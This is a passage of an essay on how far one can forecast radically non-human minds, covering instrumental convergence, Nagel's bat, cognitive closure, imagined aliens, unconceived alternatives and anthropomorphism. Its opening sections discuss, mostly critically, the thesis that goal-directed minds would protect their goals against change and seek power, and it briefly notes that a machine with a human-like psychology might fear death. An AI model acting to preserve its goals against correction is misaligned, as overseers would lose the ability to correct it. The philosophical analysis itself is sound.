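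Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false. His results show that the thesis doesn't follow from rationality alone. They are less informative about the goals real minds are likely to have, because in his model an agent's score for one outcome is independent of its score for any other. An agent might love a world with a million paperclips and hate a world with a million and one. Goals that come from evolution or design are usually more orderly. If an agent wants more of something, such as paperclips, offspring or knowledge, extra resources will often help, and the convergence argument regains much of its force. Observations of existing AI systems can help show which kind of goal is more realistic.

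Even goal preservation, which does best in Gallow's analysis, has critics. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the necessary means. But an agent that abandons its goal no longer has it, so it never has the goal while failing to serve it. The natural reply is that the agent decides while it still has the goal, and can foresee that the change will make success less likely. The dispute is over whether that foresight gives the agent a decisive reason to refuse the change.

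Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it is for an action to promote a goal. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that neither of the two main accounts, one based on probability and the other on how well an action fits a goal, supports the dangerous version of the conclusion. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are more sympathetic to convergence, but point out that wanting power doesn't imply wanting to destroy everyone else. States seek power but usually don't destroy their neighbours, partly because they place some value on the people who live there.

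The argument is most useful to a forecaster as a conditional. If a mind has stable, long-term goals that more resources would help it achieve, it will probably protect itself and its goals, and gather resources where they are easy to get. This could be true of a mind that counts grains of sand or one that does philosophy, so a forecaster can infer very little else about the mind from it.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

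Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner. The standard rating system makes this exact. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 400 Elo points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The spectator can't predict the individual moves nearly as well. If she could reliably predict the grandmaster's next move, she could play it herself and would be just as strong. A wider gap in strength makes the result easier to predict but may make the moves harder for her to understand.

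Forecasters often argue that we may be unable to guess which technology a much more intelligent being would invent, but might still expect it to get what it wants.

A spectator can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a weaker player because the spectator knows that both want to win. If the grandmaster wanted to lose, perhaps to encourage a child, his skill would make a loss more likely. We usually lack this knowledge of goals when forecasting a non-human mind. If it is intelligent, we can infer that it will probably succeed, but not at what. Instrumental subgoals, which are useful for many final goals, let us predict only some of its behavior. Most chess players try to keep their queen whatever their plan, but strong players sometimes sacrifice it. Similarly, we should expect a mind that generally values resources to give them up sometimes.

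Ratings also come from many recorded games between players under the same rules. Nobody has a comparable record for a mind from a planet a billion years older than ours. If a forecaster assumes that such a mind is more capable than we are in every way, predicting that it would win a contest nearly repeats the assumption.

Greater intelligence helps more with some tasks than with others, so even a correct forecast of superior intelligence doesn't imply success at everything. Two sensible adults will draw at noughts and crosses, and a superintelligence would do no better against either of them. A mind as wide as Earth's orbit could be far more intelligent than any human and still have to wait 1,000 seconds for a signal from its other side.

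## Can a radically non-human mind be imagined?

Many people feel that a truly alien mind is beyond human imagination, and some conclude that nobody can forecast one. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by imagining a mind. For example, we can calculate that light would take 1,000 seconds to cross a mind as wide as Earth's orbit without having any idea what such a mind would be like.

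### From the inside, from the outside, and by proof

People often understand each other through a kind of imitation. To imagine someone else's fear, we put ourselves into a state that resembles fear. Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, calls this sympathetic imagination. He contrasts it with perceptual imagination, in which we put ourselves into a state like the one we would be in if we saw the thing. We can imagine a frightened person in both ways, but a rock only perceptually.

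Describing a mind from the outside requires much less than imagining it from the inside. Biologists can explain how a swarm of honeybees chooses a nest site without knowing what it is like to be the swarm, or whether it is like anything.

We can also prove things about objects that nobody can picture, such as a four-dimensional cube. A square has 4 corners and a cube has 8. Each extra dimension doubles the number, so a four-dimensional cube has 16 corners and an n-dimensional cube has 2ⁿ.

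In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats every mind as a piece of software and proves, among other things, that there are infinitely many possible minds. Changing a number that a program remembers produces a different program, and there is no largest number, so the number of possible programs is infinite. But two minds that differ only in a remembered number hardly have different forms, and the proof doesn't cover minds that are not software, if there are any. It also gives a forecaster no reason to expect one kind of mind more than another.

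### Nagel's bat

Most bats find their way by echolocation. They make high-pitched cries and use the echoes to judge the distance, size, shape and movement of objects. Nagel takes it for granted that bats have experiences, and argues that we can't imagine them:

1. We can only build what we imagine out of our own experience.
2. Echolocation doesn't work like any human sense, so we have no reason to think it feels like anything we have experienced.
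3. If we imagine having webbed arms and bad eyesight, and spending the day upside down in an attic, we learn at most what it would be like for us to behave like a bat.
4. We can't get from there to the bat's own experience by adding to ours, subtracting from it or modifying it.
5. Therefore we can form only a "schematic conception" of what it is like to be a bat.

Nagel thinks that even with a schematic conception of a bat's experience, we can describe echolocation as a form of three-dimensional forward perception, and can believe that bats feel some version of pain, fear, hunger and lust. He expects that we would be unable to describe some minds on other planets even in such general terms.

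Nagel argues that our inability to imagine a bat's experience doesn't show that bats have no definite experience. Intelligent Martians built very differently from us might fail to imagine human experience and conclude that there is nothing precise it is like to be human. We know they would be wrong, and we would be making the same mistake if we concluded the same about bats.

The second premise is weaker than the others, and Nagel half concedes this in a note. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane. Someone who knew what that was like might be able to imagine, very roughly, what a bat's much finer sonar was like. He accepts that other minds lie on a continuum, and that we only partially understand even other people. On this view, an octopus's mind is harder to imagine than a chimpanzee's, but imagination doesn't stop working at any particular animal.

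He also proposes an "objective phenomenology", which would describe the structure of an experience to creatures that couldn't have it. Colour vision suggests how this might work. People with ordinary colour vision can match almost any colour by mixing three lights, because their eyes have three types of cone cell. Many birds have four types, so a person can understand that a bird's colours probably vary in one more dimension than ours, without being able to imagine the extra colours.

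The bat argument applies directly to only one of the five layers of form, experience. Nagel says that human scientists face no comparable obstacle in studying a bat's brain, and that Martians might learn more about our brains than we ever will. The argument also leaves organisation and cognitive abilities open to study. Goals are mostly open too, since a biologist can see what a bat pursues and avoids without sharing its feelings.

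### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn made a more general claim in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the concept of an electron, and armadillos to elementary arithmetic. Electrons are real even though monkeys can't think about them, and McGinn sees no reason to assume that human minds are open to everything.

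He thinks humans cannot grasp whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, because neither introspection nor studying the brain can lead us to it. He argues that through introspection we find our experience but not how it depends on the brain. When we study the brain, we find things arranged in space, and we can explain those observations without mentioning consciousness.

McGinn predicts from this that however large our descendants' frontal lobes become, they still won't be able to solve the problem as long as they form their concepts from perception and introspection. A mind that could think about brains the way we think about numbers might solve it easily, but such a mind would be very different from ours. If he's right, a forecaster can't assume that greater intelligence would let a mind understand everything.

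Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that "understanding" can mean either representing something accurately or grasping a theory intuitively. A student can intuitively grasp Ptolemy's astronomy even though the Sun doesn't go round the Earth, and we might have a true theory that nobody can intuitively grasp. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence concerns bafflement, which shows at most that the true theory of consciousness would feel mysterious to us. Scientists might still be able to write it down and test it.

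The distinction is useful but doesn't fully answer him, because his argument about introspection and perception concerns where concepts come from as well as how puzzled people feel. The argument does rely on bafflement at one important step, where he asks readers to think of any observable property of the brain that would remove the mystery and predicts that they will fail. But people have often been unable to think of an explanation that somebody later found.

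Closure could in principle affect any layer of form. For example, an advanced mind might have goals we lack the concepts to describe. But a mind can often predict things it has no concept of. A dog can't understand what a salary is, yet it can learn that its owner leaves every weekday morning.

### Maps of possible minds

Even if we can't imagine unfamiliar minds one by one, we might still be able to say how they relate to the minds we know, as Sloman proposed in 1984. He started from the claim that "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind" (quoted by the science writer Ball, 2022) and illustrated it with the differences between adults and infants, between cultures, between humans, chimpanzees, dogs and mice, and between all of these and machines.

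Sloman wanted researchers to study these differences systematically. In later work, he distinguished the space of possible designs from the space of "niches", the sets of requirements a design might have to meet. Several designs can suit the same niche, each with its own advantages. For example, an animal that hunts in the dark needs to locate its prey, and it could do so by hearing, smell, heat or touch. Someone who knows the niche can therefore narrow down the possible designs without imagining life as any of the animals.

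He also rejected the idea of "one major boundary between things with and without minds" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2022) and argued that the space contains many discontinuities. Extrapolating from one mind to its neighbours is therefore risky, because a small change in design might remove an ability altogether, such as an animal's ability to learn from others.

It is difficult to choose the axes for a map of possible minds. Ball admits, in Next Big Idea Club's *The Book of Minds*, that nobody yet knows what they should be. Without them, it makes little sense to ask whether an octopus is closer to a human than an ant colony is, because the answer depends on which differences count. Solé and colleagues used measures of complexity, while Shanahan chose axes that bear much more directly on whether we could recognise another mind.

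Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, uses "conscious exotica" for beings that are conscious but extremely different from anything in Earth's biology. In an essay of 2016 he had plotted minds on two axes, one for how closely their behaviour resembles ours and one for their capacity for consciousness. The corners of his map look roughly like this:

| | Little or no capacity for consciousness | Large capacity for consciousness |
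|---|---|---|
| Very human-like behaviour | A convincing imitation of a person, if one is possible without consciousness | Humans |
| Very unfamiliar behaviour | A brick | Conscious exotica |

The map helps separate strangeness from lack of consciousness, which people easily confuse, since a strange creature can still be conscious. It is less helpful for describing what a strange mind is like, because it shows how much a mind differs from a human one but not in what ways. An intelligent colony and an intelligent cloud could occupy the same point on the map and have almost nothing else in common.

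### Could a mind be conscious and forever beyond us?

Shanahan thinks it is misguided to suppose that the far corner of the map might contain minds so strange that we could never tell whether they were conscious. He bases his argument on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. If a word referred only to something private, nobody could check whether a speaker was using it correctly, so it would have no use in a shared language. According to Shanahan, our words for consciousness therefore have meaning only through what is public, such as bodies, brains and behaviour. He rejects the assumption that a further fact could stay hidden forever behind everything public, but he doesn't conclude that consciousness is an illusion.

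He thinks that in practice we would have to get to know an exotic being by interacting with it in a world we shared. We might or might not then come to treat it as a fellow conscious creature.

Seth disagrees in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, where he writes that whether something is conscious is a matter of fact that social or linguistic consensus doesn't determine. Nagel's Martian example supports this view, because the Martians would be wrong to think that humans had no definite experience even if every one of them agreed.

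Shanahan could reply that the Martians hadn't spent enough time with us, because human behaviour and human brains are as public to them as to anyone. This reply works reasonably well for Martians who can visit, but less well for a mind that takes 28 hours over a thought and lives around another star. Humans might never share enough of a world with it to learn how to talk about it. Shanahan would then have to say that there is no clear answer to whether it is conscious, whereas Seth would say that there is an answer but we couldn't find it.

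Both views are compatible with a more modest claim of ignorance. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that people don't know whether AI systems will soon be conscious, and won't know before they have built thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is disputed. He bases this on the slow progress of consciousness science, not on any permanent limit.

The dispute matters a great deal to anyone deciding how to treat an exotic being, but less to a forecaster. Nobody could check a prediction that some mind will be undetectably conscious, whether the prediction has no clear meaning, as Shanahan holds, or might be true, as Seth holds. A forecaster can do better by predicting observable behavior, for instance that the creature will protect an injured body part and learn to avoid what injured it.

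### Drawing animals from another planet

Philosophers ask what people are able to imagine, while psychologists have found that what people actually come up with is far less varied than it could be.

In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward published a series of experiments in which college students imagined, drew and described animals that lived on another planet. Although they could invent whatever they liked, most drew creatures with eyes, legs, and symmetrical left and right sides. Asking people to use their wildest imagination made little difference. In a 1997 follow-up, Ward and Cynthia Sifonis told participants to make their creatures wildly different from Earth animals, and found similar results.

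Familiar features also tended to appear in familiar combinations. When Ward told participants that a creature had feathers, they were more likely to give it wings and a beak. He called this pattern "structured imagination", because people seemed to start with what they knew about animals and then modify it. Birdsell, in *Creative Cognition*, later gave people a similar task, drawing and describing a creature on a distant planet, and also concluded that they relied on structured imagination.

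In a related experiment, researchers asked people to imagine extraterrestrials and specified some of their attributes. Participants made the creatures' bodies more human when those attributes were ones that people consider central to being human, such as intelligence, emotional complexity or opposable thumbs. This is especially relevant to forecasts of minds because merely hearing that a creature was intelligent apparently made people more likely to give it a human-like body.

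The instructions may have caused some of this. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* raises the objection that such experiments themselves cue familiar examples. The word "animal", for instance, brings familiar animals to mind. The paper describes an alternative in which participants saw a group of abstract shapes and had to invent another member of the same category, so that the materials suggested fewer everyday examples. Ward's students may also have thought that an animal without eyes or legs would be a bad answer.

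The drawings are therefore better evidence of what people think of first than of what they could think of with more time and different instructions. Not every familiar feature was a mistake, since convergent evolution makes eyes a reasonable forecast. The students may have made a good prediction for a poor reason, but their agreement is no evidence that aliens have eyes, because they all started from the same Earth animals.

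### Humans in funny suits

Science fiction fans call aliens who are too familiar "humans in funny suits", a term the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has adopted. He is more concerned with the aliens' minds than their bodies, so even a creature made of crystal counts if she thinks like an English speaker from around the year 2000. Old illustrations show slimy monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists probably hadn't reasoned about what slime monsters find attractive, but found the women attractive and didn't notice that this was a fact about themselves.

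Yudkowsky's explanation, which resembles Nagel's first premise, is that our ancestors had to predict other humans and did so largely by using their own brains as a model. This works well when the other brain is built in much the same way, but fails when the other mind has emotions we don't have, or no emotions at all. He offers natural selection as an extreme case, because it produces complicated designs without wanting or feeling anything.

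The economist Robin Hanson objected that a general warning against assuming aliens are like us is almost useless, because anyone who takes it seriously can only become less certain about everything. A warning about judgment when drunk is much more useful, because people can trust themselves less when drunk and more when sober. Hanson wanted to know in which situations, and about which features, people were most likely to wrongly assume that aliens resemble us.

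The experiments on imagined extraterrestrials give people reason to be particularly suspicious of a human-like body they gave a creature just after deciding it was intelligent. As Ward's feathers suggest, forecasters can also check whether anything besides the example of Earth animals connects each feature with the others. The beak fails this check unless the forecaster can explain why feathered creatures would need one.

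Fiction is weak evidence about the limits of imagination. Television producers have to put actors in costumes, and novelists want readers to care about their characters. Some writers may have decided that a convincing alien was impossible or unsellable, and told a good story instead.

### Lem's ocean

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem tried harder than most to avoid the fault. *Solaris* (1961) concerns a planet with a vast, active ocean that human scientists have studied for generations. In *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction*, Matthews (2023) writes that the scientists can't agree on what the ocean is. Some call it sentient, and others call it a colloid that controls gravity. One character asks what contact would mean if the two sides had nothing they could exchange.

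The ocean somehow reads the memories of the people in the research station and produces a living copy of someone from each person's past. Nobody learns why. The copies might be an experiment, a gift, an attack, or something humans have no word for.

Lem changes almost every layer of form. The ocean's body isn't made of cells, there is only one individual, and its goals remain unknown. He doesn't try to narrate its experience. But Matthews points out that by the end, the narrator accepts that the ocean "lived, thought and acted", and that it had noticed the humans. Readers can therefore still recognise it as a mind, which they couldn't do if Lem had also removed perception and action.

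Other novelists change one layer and keep more of the rest. Matthews discusses the Weaver in China Miéville's *Perdido Street Station*, a giant spider that acts to make the pattern of reality more beautiful. Humans also care about beauty, but the Weaver's goal is foreign enough to make its actions hard to predict. In a story by Hiroshi Yamamoto, robots attach complex numbers to their words for emotions, so two kinds of love can differ only in their imaginary part. Readers can follow the notation without knowing how the two feelings differ.

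The ocean in *Solaris* could do nearly anything, so the book gives us hardly any grounds for expecting one action over another. An author can avoid human assumptions by leaving the alien unexplained, but a forecaster can't make predictions that way.

### Possibilities that nobody has listed

The difficulty so far has been describing a mind that somebody has at least thought of. The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford raised a different problem in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered. Stanford argues that historically it often wasn't. Scientists repeatedly accepted one theory before anyone had conceived of another that fitted the same evidence about as well and that later scientists adopted.

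One of Stanford's main cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin thought that parts of a parent's body sent tiny particles to the reproductive organs, and that these particles carried the parent's traits to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and offspring might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. Darwin was careful and imaginative, but he couldn't weigh evidence for an option that hadn't occurred to him.

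An unconceived alternative is a possibility that nobody has thought of, so it gets no explicit probability. Forecasters can't describe it, but they can reserve some probability for "none of the above". The size of that share matters, as a small example shows.

Suppose astronomers find an artificial object drifting through the solar system and want to know what kind of mind built it. They list three options: separate individuals, a colony, or a network of machines. They give these probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. They then find a clue that individuals would leave 10 per cent of the time, while a colony or a network would leave it only 1 per cent of the time. If the list is complete, Bayes' rule gives individuals a new probability of

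(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.01) = 0.05 / 0.055,

or about 91 per cent.

Now suppose they had first set aside 20 per cent for a kind of builder nobody had thought of, reducing the three listed options to 40, 24 and 16 per cent. To update on the clue, they would also need to know how likely it would be if the builder were of an unlisted kind.

| Set aside at the start | Chance of the clue from an unlisted kind of mind | Separate individuals, after the clue | Something unlisted, after the clue |
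|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 91% | 0% |
| 20% | 1% | 87% | 4% |
| 20% | 10% | 63% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% | 28% | 69% |

In every row, individuals are still about 17 times as probable as a colony, so the clue is as useful as before for comparing the listed options. But the astronomers' confidence in their preferred option falls from 91 per cent to somewhere between 87 and 28 per cent, depending on a number they have no good way to find, because nobody knows what an unconceived kind of mind would be likely to do.

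It is nearly as hard to say how much to set aside. Stanford's history suggests the share should be substantial for fundamental theories about things nobody can observe directly, but a collection of striking cases doesn't give a percentage. Critics also reply that science now has far more people and better methods, so it may miss fewer alternatives than it did in Darwin's day. That reply is stronger for heredity, which thousands of biologists can test, than for minds a billion years from now.

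Statisticians can estimate how much remains unseen with a method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is estimated as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If a collector has caught 100 butterflies, and 10 of them are the only ones of their species in the collection, the chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species is about 10 per cent.

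We could try this on mammals, birds and octopuses, the independent cases of flexible intelligence discussed earlier. If each counts as its own kind of mind, all three kinds have appeared once, and the estimate is 3/3, or 100 per cent. If mammals and birds count as one kind because both have a vertebrate brain, only the octopus is unique, and the estimate is 1/3. If all three count as one kind, "animal with neurons", no kind has appeared only once, and the estimate is zero. Three observations from one planet are far too few for the method, which also assumes that they are a random sample. But the example does show that the share depends on how finely the forecast divides minds into kinds.

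Coarse options also protect a forecaster against alternatives nobody has conceived. The options "made of living cells" and "not made of living cells" cover every possible mind, so the forecaster can reserve no probability for anything else. A more detailed list, such as "carbon-based animal, colony of insects, silicon computer", leaves out many possibilities.

### When a failure of imagination spoils a forecast

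To test whether a failure of imagination weakens a forecast, one can ask whether the forecaster would have predicted something different if they could have imagined what they missed. Someone who learned how echolocation feels would not predict a bat's flight any better, unless the feeling also revealed something about how the bat uses its echoes. Otherwise, not knowing the feeling would weaken only a forecast about the bat's experience. Similarly, people can make predictions with a theory that nobody intuitively grasps, provided they can calculate with it.

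The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, failed the test. In 1862 he calculated that the Sun had probably not shone for more than 100 million years, and that it could not keep Earth habitable for many million years longer. He considered chemical reactions and the heat released as the Sun's matter fell together, but nobody had yet conceived of nuclear fusion, which would have completely changed his forecast. To his credit, he made an exception for energy sources "now unknown to us", though he did not assign it a probability.

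Projecting human features onto an alien can also spoil a forecast by filling gaps in the description with details that nobody has argued for. A forecaster with good reason to expect an intelligent creature may give it two hands and a desire for status without noticing. Each added detail makes the forecast less probable, but it may also make the forecaster more confident because the creature becomes easier to picture.

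Echolocation was once an unconceived alternative. In the 1790s the naturalist Lazzaro Spallanzani found that blinded bats could still avoid obstacles, while bats with blocked ears could not. He couldn't explain this because people can't hear the bats' cries. Donald Griffin and a colleague detected them with an instrument in the late 1930s. Before then, someone predicting how animals on a dark planet would find their way might have listed touch, smell and very sensitive eyes, but would have left out echolocation, one of the best solutions on Earth. They would still have been right if they had made the less specific prediction that animals flying fast in the dark would have some way to detect obstacles at a distance.

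## When is anthropomorphism a mistake?

Robin Hanson's complaint that general warnings against imagining human-like aliens help nobody also applies to animals. Animal researchers have spent more than a century looking for more specific guidance. Unlike people who write about aliens, they can test whether a particular chimpanzee is frightened or a particular crow has understood a puzzle.

### Attributing human traits

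Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something non-human, and such attributions can be true, as "the dog is hungry" often is. Many writers nevertheless define anthropomorphism as a mistake. *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* cites a textbook definition on which people usually make such attributions "without sound justification", and uses the term anthropectomy for the opposite habit of withholding human qualities from animals. If anthropomorphism were wrong by definition, we would have to know what a dog's mind was like before we could tell whether its owner had anthropomorphised it.

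In *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*, the philosopher Mike Dacey (2017) treats anthropomorphism as a way of thinking in which we understand other minds by analogy with our own. He focuses mostly on the automatic version, which he calls intuitive anthropomorphism, where we unconsciously interpret an animal's behaviour as we would a person's. The resulting interpretation may be right or wrong.

His best example is a 1961 photograph of Ham, a chimpanzee on his way to the capsule that would carry him into space. Ham is showing a "fear grin", which looks to people like a grin of excitement. He had good reason to be afraid, since people had strapped him into a seat. Even people who know about the fear grin still see a happy chimpanzee. Anyone who misreads the photograph attributes the wrong state to Ham but doesn't overestimate his intelligence, because fear requires about as much intelligence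 as happiness.

### Seeing minds in triangles

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with an opening in one side. They asked one group of 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometric terms. Most of the others wrote about characters who chased, fought and hid from each other, and many saw the larger triangle as a bully.

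Dacey points out that the shapes only had to move irregularly and seem to respond to one another for people to see minds in them. Eyes, faces and hands have a similar effect. People also more readily attribute conscious states to animals that move at about human speed, which suggests that the same habit can also make us miss real minds. For example, a mind that took 28 hours to complete a thought might seem to be doing nothing.

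In *On Seeing Human* (2007), Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors to explain when people anthropomorphize. The first is knowledge. We know far more about people than about anything else, so we start from the human case and correct it if we know enough about the thing we are judging. The second is the wish to understand and predict, which is strongest when something behaves unexpectedly. The third is the wish for company. In later experiments, they and their colleagues found that people attributed more of a mind to unpredictable gadgets than to predictable ones, and that lonely people were more inclined to see human qualities in pets and machines.

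On this account, forecasters of alien minds are in an especially bad position, because they strongly want to predict the creature but know nothing about it that could correct their first guess.

Being careful may not be enough to prevent mistaken anthropomorphism. Dacey argues that intuitive anthropomorphism is a cognitive bias, and looks at research on racial bias to see which remedies work. In one common test, people glimpse a black or a white face and then say whether an object is a tool or a weapon. Researchers told one group to avoid using race and another to use it. Both groups made more errors that fitted the racial stereotype than people given neither instruction. In a later study, participants planned to think a particular word whenever they saw a black face. The word "safe" reduced the bias, but "accurate" did not.

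Dacey infers that telling researchers to be objective about animals probably won't help much, and that they need something specific to think about instead. He suggests a checklist of rival explanations and known errors, such as the tendency to forget that an animal performing a task may have practised it thousands of times. To find rival explanations, researchers could imagine how an insect or a computer would do the same task. A forecaster could use that method too.

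It's a sensible proposal, but the evidence for it is indirect. Racial bias and anthropomorphism may not respond to the same treatment, and Dacey acknowledges that his suggestions need testing. A large 2019 meta-analysis also found that changing people's scores on implicit bias tests doesn't reliably change their behaviour.

### Morgan's canon

The best-known rule for interpreting animals comes from the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan and is older than any of this research. Morgan had a terrier, Tony, who could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn. Tony first lifted the latch by accident while looking out through the railings, then gradually got better at it. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have concluded that Tony understood latches.

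In 1894 Morgan proposed that we should never explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it. Comparative psychologists still use this rule, known as Morgan's canon, and usually take it to mean preferring the simplest psychological process that predicts the behaviour.

The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that Morgan's canon protects us from crediting an animal with an ability it lacks, but not from denying it one it has. Suppose two explanations fit some behaviour of apes equally well, and that in such cases the more human-like explanation is true 70 per cent of the time. A researcher who always followed the canon would then be wrong 70 per cent of the time. Whether the canon is a good policy therefore depends on how often animals really have the higher ability, which is what researchers are trying to find out.

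The canon also requires a scale that ranks mental faculties from lower to higher. Maja Białek notes that Morgan assumed evolution was a linear process ending with humans. Biologists now think of evolution as a branching tree, so there is no single scale that places an octopus's abilities below ours. We would have even less idea how to rank the faculties of a creature from another planet.

Sober concluded that "The only prophylactic we need is empiricism", meaning that we should wait for evidence before choosing either explanation. Dacey considers this good advice but incomplete, because our judgement of how much evidence is enough may be biased. It is also of limited use to forecasters, who often have to make predictions before there is any evidence.

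### Anthropodenial and anthropofabulation

The primatologist Frans de Waal named the opposite error anthropodenial, the refusal to recognise traits that humans and other animals share. He complained about scientists who described a tickled chimpanzee's laughter as "vocalized panting". He argued that if two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes are responsible. Otherwise evolution must have produced the same behaviour in two different ways within a few million years.

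The best reply comes from the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, who suggested that humans may have inherited an old behaviour and later evolved a new way of understanding it. Chimpanzees follow another's gaze, as people do, but in the 1990s he and Timothy Eddy found that young chimpanzees begged for food about as often from a person with a bucket over her head as from one who could see them. Perhaps they followed gaze without understanding that eyes see. Later experiments made this explanation less convincing. When Brian Hare and colleagues had chimpanzees compete for food, low-ranking animals preferred pieces that a dominant rival couldn't see. Researchers still disagree about what the chimpanzees understood, and we can't settle the question from shared ancestry alone.

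De Waal didn't accept every kind of anthropomorphism. He distinguished asking what you would do in an animal's place from asking what the animal would do, given its own senses and way of life. Jesús Rivas and Gordon Burghardt, who study reptiles, identified a related mistake that they called anthropomorphism by omission. We may avoid crediting a rattlesnake with human feelings but still assume that it has only abilities we have, and so forget that it can sense the heat of a mouse in the dark.

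In 2013, the philosopher Cameron Buckner added a third error, anthropofabulation, which is measuring animals against an exaggerated picture of human thought. A sceptic might make this error by arguing that a chimpanzee doesn't really understand what others see because it relies on cues such as the direction of a face. People also rely on such cues much of the time, and don't usually work out from first principles what someone else knows. The tests may also be unequal. The primatologist Christophe Boesch complained that children in comparative experiments often sat near a parent and dealt with a member of their own species, while the apes were behind bars and dealt with a human.

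Buckner advises finding out how humans actually do a task before deciding that an animal does it differently. But if we set the standard for a human ability too low, almost anything will meet it. Even a thermostat responds to its surroundings. Some human achievements, such as proving theorems, also depend on careful reasoning that most people rarely do, and someone who asks whether a species could build a radio telescope is asking about achievements of that kind. Forecasters therefore have to say whether they mean what people typically do or what a few people can do with training, paper and help.

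### When the human case is good evidence

We can't tell from any of these rules whether to favor anthropomorphism in a new case. That depends on why the other creature would resemble us, and there are at least three possible reasons.

Shared ancestry is one reason to attribute human mental mechanisms to another species. Suppose a mental mechanism has a 10 per cent chance of evolving along any one branch of the family tree. Humans and chimpanzees might both have it because it evolved once in their common ancestors, with a probability of about 10 per cent, or because it evolved separately in each lineage, with a probability of about 1 per cent. If both species behave as though they have the mechanism, common inheritance is therefore roughly ten times as likely as separate evolution. For humans and octopuses, the same reasoning favours separate evolution. Their last common ancestor was probably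 a tiny worm, and if the worm already had the mechanism, clams and sea urchins must have lost it.

A shared problem is another reason to expect similar abilities. Animals that hide food have to find it again, so we can expect them to have a good memory for places whether or not they are related to us. This inference is safer about what a creature can do than about how it does it. A family and a swarm of honeybees both choose a home from among alternatives, but no individual bee has to compare them.

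Anthropomorphism is easier to justify when humans and the other animal share a mechanism. When researchers inject acid into the lips of trout, the fish rub their lips on the gravel, and morphine reduces the rubbing. Morphine acts on the same kind of nerve pathway in trout and humans, which makes it more reasonable to think that trout feel something like pain, although some biologists still doubt it. Similar behaviour alone would be much weaker evidence, because people also see intentions in Heider and Simmel's animated triangles.

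| Reason to expect a resemblance | Chimpanzee | Octopus | Mind with no common ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ancestry | Strong | Weak, since the common ancestor was very simple | None |
| Shared problem | Strong where its way of life overlaps with ours | Good for finding food and avoiding predators | Possible, if we know what its surroundings demand |
| Shared mechanism | Strong | Partial: nerve cells in a very different arrangement | Unknown until somebody examines one |

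If a mind shares no ancestor with us, common ancestry gives no reason to expect it to resemble ours. Similar mechanisms could still support that inference, but only after somebody had studied the creature, so they are little help to a forecaster without a specimen. A careful copy of a human brain would be an exception. Language models also have a link to us that an alien would lack, because they learn from human writing.

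We can mostly base predictions about an evolved alien on problems it would share with us, such as the injuries and free-riders that Bostrom thought it might care about. But we can't assume it would have embarrassment, humour or a love of music without showing that its circumstances would favour them, and we don't know for certain why humans have music.

We easily assume more of human nature than the argument supports, because we are used to seeing intelligence alongside other human traits. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, argue that researchers often conflate human intelligence with human psychology in general. They note that nobody knows how human-like the psychology of a generally intelligent system would have to be. It might need some source of motivation, but not necessarily ours. They expect that a machine with a human-like psychology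 would probably fear death as people do, but we couldn't predict that fear from knowing only that a machine was intelligent.

### Wade's beetles

People can also anthropomorphise a process. In the 1960s the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that many animals limit their own breeding so that the group doesn't exhaust its food. Groups that bred too fast would die out, and restrained groups would replace them. This is group selection, the survival or spread of whole populations at the expense of others.

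But selection also acts within each group. An animal that ignores the limit leaves more offspring than its restrained neighbours, so its descendants gradually take over. According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, group selection works best when groups are small, consist of close relatives, rarely exchange members and die out completely when they fail. Most biologists think these conditions are too rare in nature for Wynne-Edwards's theory to explain much, though the argument continues.

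Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, created laboratory conditions favourable to group selection in the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. Every 37 days he selected whole populations by their number of adults, favouring the largest in one treatment and the smallest in another. Control populations showed what happened without selection between groups.

The control populations shrank from more than 200 adults to about 50 over nine of these intervals. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds of selection, the populations Wade had selected for large size averaged 178 adults, and those he had selected for small size averaged 20. So group selection worked, producing an almost ninefold difference between the two treatments.

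Flour beetles can keep their numbers down by eating each other's young. Wade found that changes in cannibalism helped explain the differences between his treatments. Someone wondering how a group of beetles might limit its numbers would probably think of smaller families, because that is the solution most people would find acceptable.

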